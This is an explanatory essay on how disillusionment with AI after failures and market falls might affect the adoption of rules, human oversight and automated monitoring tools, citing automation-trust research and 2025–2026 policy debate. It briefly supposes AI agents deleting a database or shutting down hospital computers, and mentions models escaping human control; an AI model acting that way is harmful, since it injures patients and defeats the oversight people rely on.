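# How disillusionment with AI after failures affects the adoption of safety measures

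## What counts as disillusionment, and what counts as a safety measure

Disillusionment with AI is a broad fall in people's expectations of artificial intelligence, or in their trust in it, after failures or unmet promises. A safety measure is anything meant to limit harm from AI, such as a law, a person who checks the output or a program that monitors another program. People who have lost faith in AI might demand more protection from it. They might also reject safety measures that are themselves AI, as many of the newer ones are, or stop worrying about a technology they now regard as mostly sales talk. No general collapse of faith in AI has happened as of December 2026, so the question is what would follow if one did.

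Suppose doctors at a hospital use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. The scribe lists a drug the patient never took, nobody notices, and another doctor relies on the note to write a prescription that makes the patient ill. A month later, a supplier offers the hospital an AI tool that checks every prescription for dangerous doses and combinations.

The scribe's part in this story is realistic. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and then found invented drug use in a medical letter. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes making these errors. Twenty-seven of these products are in use, and none is a regulated medical device.

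A nurse who remembers the accident may want to avoid AI altogether, while the medical director may want the prescription checker because of the accident. Neither reaction has much to do with how well the checker works, since it is a different program from the scribe and makes different mistakes.

### Kinds of failure and kinds of measure

A shortfall is a failure in which AI does less than its makers promised but injures no one. For example, an AI scribe saves no time, so the hospital doesn't renew the contract. A harmful failure causes injury, loss or a serious security breach. Which of the two occurs depends partly on luck. If software invents a drug in a medical letter, the same mistake is a shortfall if the patient spots it and a harmful failure if an anaesthetist acts on it.

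Warning and safety tools fail through misses (no warning when something is wrong) and false alarms (a warning when nothing is wrong). A miss can lead to injury, so this category overlaps with harmful failure. It still needs separate treatment because people lose trust in the safety measure itself.

Safety measures also come in three kinds. Rules include a law that makes scribe manufacturers apply for a medical device licence, or a hospital policy that keeps scribes out of the emergency department. Human oversight means that a person reviews, approves or can overrule what an AI system does, such as a doctor reading and signing each drafted note. An automated safety tool is software, often itself AI, that watches for or blocks harmful behaviour by AI or its users. Examples include a program that stops an AI agent before it deletes a database and the prescription checker, at least in a hospital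 where prescriptions are based on AI-written notes.

These measures require very different amounts of trust in AI. A legislator can vote for a licensing rule while believing that every AI product is worthless, and a voter can tell a pollster she supports the rule because she believes the same. Human oversight doesn't require trust in AI either, but it does take time and attention. If a hospital bought an AI scribe to save doctors' time, checking its notes uses up some of the time saved. An automated safety tool does require trust, because both the people who buy it and the people who act on its warnings must believe it can be right where a person was wrong. So a single accident could speed up the adoption of a licensing rule and stop the adoption of an automated prescription checker.

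The effect on safety measures also depends on the type of failure. Legislators have much more reason to act when AI injures someone than when an AI scribe fails to save time. The scribe's failure may even suggest that AI is too weak to need rules. After repeated false alarms, staff across a hospital ward might start dismissing warnings even if their opinion of AI in general hasn't changed.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

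Most of the vocabulary on this subject comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controllers, done well before chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the automation.

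Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and people act on their intentions only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether people use a system. A hospital doctor may distrust an AI scribe but keep using it because the alternative is two hours of typing every evening. A survey showing a drop in trust is therefore not evidence that people have changed their behavior.

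Trust calibration is the match between how far people trust a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of overtrust. Its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe distrust among some paper mill operators, who rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

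Parasuraman and Riley named the resulting behaviour in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much. It includes complacency, which means checking the automation too little because one trusts it too much. Disuse is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion when people choose a human over a better algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Parasuraman and Riley's third term, abuse, applies when designers and managers automate a job without regard to the effect on the people left in it. They argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. It would be abuse, for example, if a hospital installed an AI scribe, shortened every appointment and left doctors to find the errors in whatever time remained.

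An invented example shows how miscalibration can cause errors. An aid correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 prescriptions as safe or dangerous. One pharmacist follows its advice 99% of the time and another 40% of the time, both regardless of whether the advice is good. Working alone, each would be right 70% of the time.

| Out of 1,000 prescriptions | Follows the aid 99% of the time | Follows the aid 40% of the time |
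|---|---|---|
| Correct advice ignored (of 900) | 9 | 540 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | 99 | 40 |
| Right decisions overall | 898 | 780 |

Disuse of the aid leads the distrustful pharmacist to get 118 more prescriptions wrong. The trusting pharmacist does almost exactly as well as the aid alone, and so is close to useless as a check on its errors. Following the aid exactly 90% of the time, to match its reliability, would not solve the problem either if the pharmacist still picked the other 10% at random, because the useful skill is knowing which advice to doubt.

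For warning tools, researchers divide the behaviour further. Compliance means acting when the tool gives a warning, and reliance, in a narrower sense than Lee and See's, means staying at ease when it gives none. The two can differ even in a well-calibrated user. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the aid is right 90% of the time about dangerous and safe ones alike. It then flags 9 of the 10 dangerous prescriptions and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of its 108 warnings are correct, about one in twelve, while 891 of the 892 prescriptions it doesn't flag are safe. A pharmacist who doubts each warning but is at ease without one has understood this tool quite well, although a one-in-twelve chance of danger still makes a flagged prescription worth checking.

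This arithmetic underlies one of Parasuraman and Riley's main claims, that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. They blame much of the problem on designers who set up alarms by trading false alarms against misses without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. The rarer the condition, the larger the share of warnings that are false.

Lee and See also distinguish trust by its functional specificity, which bears directly on the hospital's decision. When specificity is high, a person trusts each function of a system according to how well it works; when it is low, the person holds one attitude to the whole system. A doctor with highly specific trust would stop believing the scribe's drug lists but judge the prescription checker on its own record, whereas a doctor with unspecific trust would distrust "the AI" altogether. In research on trust between people, Lee and See found no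 reliable relationship between trust in general and trust in a particular person. This gives some reason to doubt that a bad opinion of AI at large settles how staff will treat one tool, but the comparison is limited because people may lump together software sold under a common label in a way they do not lump together colleagues.

Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation: performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. Most hospital staff cannot inspect how a scribe works, so their trust probably rests on its performance, and one bad note can damage it badly. For a product nobody on the ward has tried yet, staff rely on reputation and institutions instead of experience. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom strangers trust because of the profession's education and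 regulation. A licensing rule for AI tools could create trust in the same way, so rules may be a source of trust as well as a response to losing it.

These concepts are decades old, but researchers still use them. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, for instance, draws on Lee and See, and on Parasuraman and Riley, to discuss AI agents. But only newer experiments can show whether the older experimental results hold for systems that converse and act by themselves.

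### Earlier collapses, and the position in late 2026

Faith in AI has collapsed twice before, in periods researchers call the AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had delivered far less than its pioneers had promised, and Britain cut its support for the field. Around the same time, the US military's research agency, DARPA, turned away from open-ended AI research. The second collapse came in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and found them expensive to maintain and unreliable outside narrow tasks. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. Both episodes were hype collapses, meaning disillusionment that is sudden and general and usually comes with a fall in investment, and both resulted from shortfalls in what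 AI delivered. They provide little evidence about safety measures, because hardly any AI was in use outside laboratories and some company departments, and nobody was selling monitoring tools that disappointed customers could refuse.

People discussing another such episode usually borrow the phrase "trough of disillusionment" from the research firm Gartner, whose "hype cycle" runs from a peak of inflated expectations through that trough to real productivity. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, objects that AI powers many different tools, each at its own point on the curve. Stringham earns a living helping companies adopt AI, but the objection seems right, and it applies to scribes and prescription checkers too.

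Investors' doubts about AI in late 2026 are well documented. In November Bank of America surveyed 169 investors who manage $461 billion. A record 38% said companies were overinvesting, and 52% expected at least one of the giant AI data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months (John, 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*). The most commonly chosen risk was an AI bubble, named by 34% of managers, up from 23% a month earlier (Kommersant, 2026, *Bank of America*). The bank's strategists saw the end of AI euphoria but not yet much fear. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) adds that only 3% of managers predicted a recession and that, even after cutting their technology holdings, managers still held more technology stock than their benchmarks called for.

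Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) traced the early-November rout in tech stocks to the US midterm elections, higher interest rates, strained financing at smaller data-centre firms and doubts about returns. No AI accident set it off. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that voters had backed limits on data centres, and *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that data-centre stocks fell because investors expected more regulation and congressional oversight. Here the prospect of rules helped bring down the market, while most discussions of disillusionment assume the reverse order. Much of the opposition, though, concerned power grids and water rather than the safety of AI systems.

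AI shares had partly recovered by December 1, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), but fell again on December 4. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, flat over two months and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes the worry as whether AI can produce "enough profit and productivity" to justify the investment.

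That is a worry about shortfall, and some customers share it. Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that a senior Uber executive said AI was not yielding clear productivity gains for its cost. The company soon capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month. But the bills had grown because staff were using the tools so much. The heaviest-using businesses in the data Landymore cites spend around $7,500 per employee a month. Companies that ration a tool because it costs too much are in a different position from those that abandoned expert systems in the 1980s. AI's capabilities have also risen steeply through 2026, even as investors worried.

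Harmful failure therefore now looks like a more likely route to general disillusionment than shortfall, although a long run of disappointing returns could still cause it. Rising capability makes it harder to argue that AI does not work, while wider use puts AI in more places where a mistake can injure someone, often before the rules are in place, as with the 27 scribes. A market fall can happen without shortfall or harmful failure, because interest rates, debt or a vote on data centres can bring share prices down even when the software works as well as before.

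## The case that disillusionment would make safety measures harder to adopt

If AI shares collapse, politicians may conclude that AI was never going to be very important, and that the people who warned about it were wrong too. In *Bubble Politics*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks this could happen soon and would hurt policies on AI risk more than it would hurt AI itself. He wrote the essay after the August 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which many users found disappointing.

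### How a market fall could discredit warnings

Leicht expects AI to change the world soon, but he thinks a bubble can still form because investors have made bets that can't all pay off. Some are betting that a few countries will run AI for the whole world, and others that every country will need its own data centres. Once it becomes clear which future is coming, investors will sell the losing bets. Governments that see prices fall may then stop supporting the industry with permits and contracts, which would frighten investors further. Leicht thinks the big developers would carry on because they already have most of the funding for the next few years of computing power.

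The people who advise governments on advanced AI have more to lose. Officials listen to them because they were right that AI would progress faster than expected. Leicht argues that, to keep making that point, they have avoided pessimistic remarks in public and repeatedly cited the most dramatic interpretations of test results and investment figures. After a crash, an official who still has their memos and remembers the investment figures is unlikely to care if an adviser only ever predicted that AI's abilities would grow, even if they are still growing. Leicht thinks that explaining the difference would only make things worse, and he advises people in this position to go quiet until discussion of AI picks up again.

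Policies against catastrophic risk are especially vulnerable to disillusionment because supporting them requires the strongest belief in fast progress. A legislator can support licences for AI scribes after reading one bad medical letter, but a law requiring developers to prove that their next model can't escape human control makes sense only to someone who thinks a model capable of escaping might exist soon. Leicht describes such policy as already "hanging on by a thread" in the United States, since the right dislikes regulation and the left doesn't believe Silicon Valley's claims about how fast AI is advancing. A crash would give both sides another excuse to dismiss it.

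He also expects a crash to strengthen populists. Environmentalists, unions and copyright holders who lost earlier fights over AI would say that the government had been pursuing something that wasn't real. Because the experts would be discredited, an ambitious politician could push through a crude crackdown instead of more careful policy.

This last step in Leicht's argument is weaker than the others. A crude crackdown is still a safety measure if its purpose is to limit harm, so this step is about which measures pass rather than how many. One of his own examples is also evidence against it. He attributes the 2025 defeat of a proposed federal ban on state AI laws to populist feeling. That defeat left California free to pass SB 53, which Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* calls the first major American AI safety bill.

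Leicht concedes that the crash may never come, because investors who sell their shares in one AI company may buy shares in another. He also concedes that a small crash might help if serious people keep their credibility, because it would separate AI policy from the fortunes of consumer products. He points out that some of the largest risks come from models that companies use internally and don't sell.

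Kelsey Piper made a related argument in a Vox newsletter in August 2024. She supported safety work because she thought machines that reason as well as people, and much faster, are probably possible and would be worth a fortune, and nobody knows how to supervise them. But she noticed that many people understood "AI safety" as the claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would arrive within a few years. If it didn't, she expected to hear a lot of "it turns out we didn't need AI safety." Piper thought people should draw the opposite conclusion and be glad of the extra time.

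Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, had told Piper that superintelligence was possible but would need a new technical approach. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who insisted AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but ended up speeding it up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can do.) Marcus thinks these advocates invited the public's confusion between what Piper considers two separate claims.

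### The reception of GPT-5

The release of GPT-5 was an early test of Piper's prediction. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, within weeks *New Scientist* wrote that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Two days after the release, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" ("Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

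Sacks's reasoning had less to do with disappointment than later accounts suggest. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his post in full. According to Sacks, doomers had predicted that one leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind, but several companies ended up with models of similar ability. He praised their progress and added that the situation could change. The economist Tyler Cowen, who endorsed the post, was "quite pleased" with GPT-5. So the argument didn't depend on a disappointing release. It also refutes less than Sacks claimed, because five evenly matched companies could each build something dangerous.

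People in Washington talked about GPT-5 as a flop. In *GPT-5*, the AI blogger Zvi quotes the safety advocate Dave Kasten, who said that "tons of people who barely use AI" had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. Leicht reported similar questions from policymakers. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that preparing for much more powerful AI would seem less urgent. All three sources work on AI policy or write about it and were worried by what they heard, but none of them cites a legislator who changed a vote.

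If officials did conclude that AI had stalled, they were mistaken. The research organisation METR estimates the length of programming task, measured by the time a human needs, that an AI model can complete half the time. According to Obsolete, this was five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5, and Transformer notes that the GPT-5 result was in line with the existing trend. Obsolete attributes GPT-5's poor reception to people comparing it with rival models a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology.

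Evidence that the disappointment changed policy is thin. Obsolete connects it to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, but Nvidia had announced in July, before GPT-5 came out, that the government would grant the licences. Zvi argues more generally that the administration was already pursuing market share for American chips and models, and that GPT-5 merely supplied its latest talking point. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* dates the turn away from existential risk to the Paris AI summit, six months before the launch. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, but Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* explains that this was also an older goal, which he pursued by order because Congress would not pass it. SB 53 still became law less than two months after GPT-5's release.

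Safety advocates were shaken but didn't give up. Obsolete's December piece on undeterred doomers drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most of those asked said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier. They worried that SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act had become vulnerable because policymakers in Washington were overreacting to short-term failures.

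In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about extinction, and AI risk returned to the news. Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). By then AI had improved so much that GPT-5's reception was no longer relevant, yet Sacks was about as dismissive as before. That supports Zvi's reading, at least for Sacks. Legislators with no fixed view may have reacted differently, but nobody seems to have studied this.

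A crash today would probably do more damage than GPT-5 did, because some critics already treat the warnings as a product of the bubble. *Time is running out for the AI house of cards* (Howell, 2026) describes AI billionaires as "scaremongering" to rescue a failing business model. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, the former technology investor Roger McNamee (2026) says that rogue technology won't kill anyone and that the real threat is to financial stability. If the market collapsed, readers who accept Howell's account would see the people behind the warnings as dishonest as well as mistaken, and a reputation for dishonesty is harder to recover from than a wrong forecast.

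### Less money and less willingness to buy

A crash could also weaken safety measures by leaving less money to pay for them, even if nobody's opinion of them changed. Safety teams rarely bring in revenue, so they are an obvious place to cut when a company needs to save money. When Twitter laid off about half its staff in November 2022, citing heavy losses, it cut nearly all of the team that studied harm from its algorithms. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that same month ended the Future Fund, a charity that had made AI safety one of its main causes and could no longer honour many of its grants.

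Other cases fit less well. Microsoft disbanded an AI ethics team in early 2023 during a round of 10,000 job cuts, but it did so while investing billions in OpenAI. OpenAI broke up its team for controlling superintelligent AI in May 2024, in the middle of the boom, and one of the team's leaders complained on leaving that safety had lost out to products. Companies evidently cut safety work when they are competing hard as well as when they are short of money. A crash would also leave less money for building more powerful models, so the balance between safety and capability could shift either way.

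A customer let down by one AI product may refuse an automated safety tool, such as the prescription checker, because it is also AI. Whether distrust spreads between products this way is an empirical question, and so is how much a safety tool's own false alarms put people off.

Rejecting automated monitoring matters most where people can't do the job instead. If a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, checking them all would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A company that rejects automated monitoring is unlikely to hire 21 checkers, so it will probably check a small sample and leave the rest unchecked. The danger comes from companies that stop trusting AI but keep using it, perhaps because they have already let go of the staff who used to do the work. A company that switches off its agents no longer needs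 to monitor them.

### Failures that injure people

Leicht's argument works for shortfalls and market falls, but it works much less well for harmful failures, which now look like the more likely route to general disillusionment. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, experts who had spent years warning about powerful AI would look right, and politicians who had called the warnings hype would have to defend that claim.

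Some failures make AI look both dangerous and incompetent, as when the scribe's invented drug injured a patient. A legislator could reasonably respond by licensing AI scribes while dismissing talk of superintelligence. That would make ordinary product rules easier to pass and rules against catastrophic risk harder to pass. The argument that disillusioned users would refuse AI safety tools applies fully to harmful failures, since a serious injury would probably put a hospital off AI more than disappointing performance would.

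People who disbelieve the warnings also do not always oppose rules. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the researchers issuing the warnings are sincere and tells readers not to believe them, but still doubts that the industry will restrain itself. AI ethics researchers often think that companies exaggerate AI's progress, yet they favour regulation. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, even Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies, though he opposes making them seek approval in advance.

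For disillusionment to make safety measures harder to adopt overall, most of the following would have to be true:

- The disillusionment comes mainly from shortfalls or falling markets, while AI is still dangerous or soon will be. If AI has really stalled, giving up on rules for much more powerful systems costs little.
- Legislators judge AI by product launches and share prices, and stay unimpressed long enough to affect what they pass. After GPT-5, AI risk was back in the headlines in about thirteen months.
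- The measures that matter most are the ones that depend on a belief in fast progress.
- Companies short of money cut safety work faster than they cut the development and use of risky AI.
- People who have seen one AI product fail also reject safety tools built with AI, and keep using AI elsewhere.

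## The case that disillusionment would make safety measures easier to adopt

Remmelt Ellen campaigns for restrictions on AI companies and thinks a market crash would be the best chance of getting them. He first argued this in October 2024, in *An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI*, and went further in *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025). He is more interested in how a crash would affect the companies than in Leicht's concern, which is how it would affect the people warning about AI.

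### A weakened industry

When investors stop funding AI companies, executives have to focus on saving them and have less time to fight proposed laws. Politicians who no longer get campaign money from the industry lose interest in its lobbyists' arguments. Journalists turn against companies they used to praise, and the public is angry about the wasted money as well as the harm. Ellen expects this period to be short, so campaigners would have to organise before it began. They could then press governments to enforce existing laws and add limits on computing power, bans on scraping data from the web, protections for workers and product liability. In an online discussion he started a few months earlier, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024), he also suggested premarket approval, which would require developers to state in advance what a model is for and independent auditors to vet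 its safety tests before it went on sale.

People can support these measures without believing in superintelligence. An illustrator may think image generators are junk and still want to stop companies from training them on her drawings. If she and others like her win a ban on scraping, large models become harder to train, including any that might have been dangerous. Ellen lists artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists, some Christians and families targeted by deepfakes among those already angry about AI, and thinks a crash would magnify their frustration. So even if Leicht is right that policies against catastrophic risk would lose support, cruder restrictions might still reduce some of that risk.

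Ellen would rather prepare for a crash than wait for an accident or near-accident to frighten governments into making new rules, partly because waiting could put many lives at risk. Nobody knows when such an accident would happen, and an AI system capable of causing one would already be powerful. The industry could still raise money afterward by promising safer versions. He also doubts that governments would react rationally, since research that makes viruses more dangerous has continued despite suspicions that it once caused a catastrophe.

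These are good reasons not to count on an accident, but they don't show that a crash would lead to stronger rules. A crash mostly hurts investors and people who lose their jobs, and what they want from Congress may have little to do with whether AI is safe.

### Ridicule and unlikely allies

Ellen concedes that people would "dismiss and ridicule" warnings about powerful AI after a crash. He also accepts that rules aimed specifically at AGI would be harder to pass, because the public would doubt that AGI was possible. Leicht predicts much the same, but the two disagree about how to respond. Leicht, who fears a populist crackdown, tells advisers to go quiet. Ellen, who hopes for something close to that crackdown, wants them to fund a movement outside AI safety, led by experienced organisers and willing to use civil disobedience.

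Some of the ridicule has already begun. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for meeting the "doom-monger" Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose latest book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scherer thinks AI is too unreliable to cause mass unemployment, let alone extinction, and wants policymakers to reject any claim that it will soon transform the economy. But he also notes that Sanders, who has supported workers for decades, and Yudkowsky both want a moratorium on building data centres. Ellen has this kind of alliance in mind, and it formed during the boom. After a crash, more people would agree with Scherer, and Sanders might find Yudkowsky an embarrassing ally.

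Ellen admits that AI safety groups are badly placed to build such alliances. They are insular, and many of their researchers and funders have worked with the companies that other campaigners want to fight.

### Would the companies really be weak?

Several people who replied to Ellen thought the companies would survive a crash without much trouble. Knight Lee expected larger firms to buy the ones that failed, as Microsoft might buy OpenAI, and saw no reason for people to use AI less. Lee thought only investors would be outraged, and that they are used to losing bets. Mitchell Porter pointed out that Google has plenty of its own money. According to Vladimir Nesov, developers can quickly cut spending on training, but data centres need years of use to pay for themselves, so a slump would hurt cloud companies most and leave developers with cheap computing power.

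Ellen replied to Lee that a failure at OpenAI or Anthropic would probably spread, because investors across the industry rely on the same promises about future returns. Lee then put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%. Ellen called Nesov's point solid and worried that researchers with cheap computers and no pressure to release products might invent more efficient kinds of AI, the opposite of what he wants from a crash. He concluded that a crash would not be enough without an organised movement.

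Cheap chips probably wouldn't produce many new competitors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, who says that AI chips lose most of their value within a few years and that large technology companies can easily afford newer ones. If he is right, the companies with the most money and lobbying experience would survive a crash.

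AI companies would also have little trouble paying for more lobbying. A company that halved a $200 billion investment budget could fund a $50 million lobbying campaign with 0.05% of the savings. And politicians may be reluctant to put new rules on an industry that is laying people off. The part of Ellen's argument about distracted executives and hostile journalists seems stronger than the part about money.

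Ellen himself has become less sure that customers would leave. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he bet $5,000 against $25,000 that a crash would happen by the end of 2026, judged by the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Early in 2026, a commenter worked out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned too much for him to win. Ellen still thinks a crash is fairly likely at some point, but now thinks investment could slump while most subscribers keep paying.

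The government might also rescue the companies. Karthik Tadepalli told Ellen that competition with China would lead even an ordinary administration to support them. Ellen disagreed, but said he might change his mind if he saw funding on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, which supports American chipmaking. In February 2025, he had already cut his estimate of the chance of a crash by August 2029 from 80% to 40%, though he raised it to 70% a month later. He made the cut because he had underestimated how quickly technology leaders would gain influence over the Trump administration. That influence is a problem for his argument, because a government close enough to the industry to prevent a crash might also protect it after one.

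A rescue could make the public angrier, though. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that another bailout of the financial system might produce "true populist movements". Companies could then lose their political support even if they kept their money, and Ellen's plan would have some chance of working.

The anger may not depend on a crash. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) recalls Tom Wheeler's prediction that rapid innovation and concentrated wealth would lead the public to demand more oversight. The data-centre votes of November 2026 came before the fall in AI shares. If people will vote for restrictions during a boom, a crash would add less support for them.

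### What governments could prepare

Asad Ramzanali, an AI policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, also wants to be ready for a crash, but his main concern is the economy. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites a J.P. Morgan forecast of $5 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure over five years. The industry would need about $650 billion in yearly revenue to justify that spending, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13 billion. OpenAI has grown a great deal since then, but the gap is still large.

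Much of Ramzanali's plan deals with how losses at one company could spread to others. For example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and an investment. Ramzanali would have Congress ban this circular investment if it helped to cause a crash. He also wants companies to disclose the debts behind their data centres, and prosecutors to pursue any fraud. His most ambitious proposal would stop AI developers from owning chip businesses or data centres. Alphabet would have to give up Google Cloud, and Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in AI companies. This proposal is based on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks.

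In Hendrix (2026), *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Ramzanali says he is planning for a crash in advance because people responding to a crisis don't have the time or imagination for big ideas, so they use existing proposals. Congress created a consumer finance regulator after the 2008 crisis partly because Elizabeth Warren had proposed one beforehand, whereas discussion of more radical reforms often came years too late.

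MacCarthy (2025), in *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts*, worries mainly about electricity bills. If a utility builds a power station for a data centre that then closes, its other customers may have to pay for it. He suggests that regulators could charge data centres a separate rate that covers these fixed costs, demand a non-refundable connection fee, and require minimum payments even if operators use less power than planned. He also wants governments to buy stranded energy assets and support useful applications of AI in areas such as healthcare and education. He assumed that language models were about as good as they would ever get, and their progress in 2026 has proved him wrong, but his advice about electricity doesn't depend on that assumption.

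| Proposal | Main purpose | Effect on the safety of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ramzanali: ban circular investment, expose hidden debt, separate developers from chips and data centres | Financial stability and competition | Indirect: less money might flow into larger models |
| Ramzanali: turn bankrupt data centres into a public cloud | Public research and competition | Depends on who uses the computers and for what |
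| Ramzanali: expand unemployment insurance, ban surveillance of workers and customers | Workers' incomes and privacy | Limits some harmful uses but doesn't make models more reliable |
| Ramzanali: make cloud companies check who their customers are | Security and regulation of cloud companies | Direct: could help to identify dangerous users |
| Ramzanali: create a digital regulator | Privacy, competition and transparency | Small, unless Congress adds safety powers |
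| MacCarthy: make data centres pay for power stations and grid upgrades | Fair electricity bills | None |
| MacCarthy: support AI in public services | Wider access to useful AI | Could add risk by putting AI where mistakes injure people |

The customer checks come closest to a rule against catastrophic misuse, and they take up part of one line in a long list. Ramzanali mentions terrorists using AI to design biological weapons, but treats that as a different crisis that needs its own plan. Congress could pass everything in the table without requiring a developer to test whether its next model would help a terrorist design such a weapon.

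So a crash could produce plenty of reform and leave AI systems about as dangerous as before. It might even make safety rules harder to pass for a while, because Congress would spend its limited time on banks, pensions and unemployment. But a new digital regulator would employ people who understand the industry, and giving an existing agency another duty is usually easier than creating a new agency. Ramzanali's point about the shelf also applies to safety advocates, who probably need to have a bill finished before a crash if they want premarket approval after it.

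### More checking after a failure

Disillusionment could also improve safety without action by Congress. A visible failure can end complacency by reminding people that the system can be wrong, so that they check more of its work and ask for a person with the authority to overrule it. Experiments on complacency give some reason to think that too much trust weakens checking.

Suppose a hospital's AI scribe writes 1,000 notes a month, of which 20, spread at random, contain a dangerous error. Before an accident, doctors read one note in ten carefully, so they catch about two of the errors. Afterwards they read half the notes carefully and catch about ten, so fewer errors reach patients even though the scribe makes as many as before. At two minutes a note, the extra reading takes a little over 13 hours a month, which is worthwhile if it prevents even one serious injury.

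Organisations can react the same way. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person supervising it was distracted by her phone. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it went back to two when it resumed testing on public roads that December. Regulators and journalists were watching the company closely by then, so the change doesn't prove that Uber's managers trusted the software less, but the accident did lead to more human oversight.

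This argument has an advantage over Ellen's because it applies to a single hospital and doesn't require a market crash. It also applies to harmful failures, where Leicht's case is weakest. A hospital board that has lost faith in AI has a strong reason to require a doctor to approve each note.

However, distrust alone doesn't give anyone the time or skill to find errors. If the board orders doctors to sign every note but keeps their appointments as short as before, they may do hardly any more checking. Doctors may also stop using the scribe and reject the prescription checker along with it.

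The pessimistic and optimistic cases therefore disagree on several points that evidence could help to settle:

- Do people drop a system after seeing it make a mistake?
- Does distrust of one AI product spread to automated safety tools?
- Do false alarms do lasting damage to people's trust in a safety tool?
- Do people who trust AI less check it better?
- Does trust come back after a failure, and how quickly?
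- Do failures and crashes lead to new safety rules?

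## How far people abandon an automated system after seeing it err

Much of the evidence that people abandon an automated system after seeing it err comes from five experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In each experiment, participants chose whether a person's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine how much money they earned.

### The forecasting experiments

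In one experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school. They read facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile at which each had performed among classmates. The researchers had built a model that made the same prediction from the same facts.

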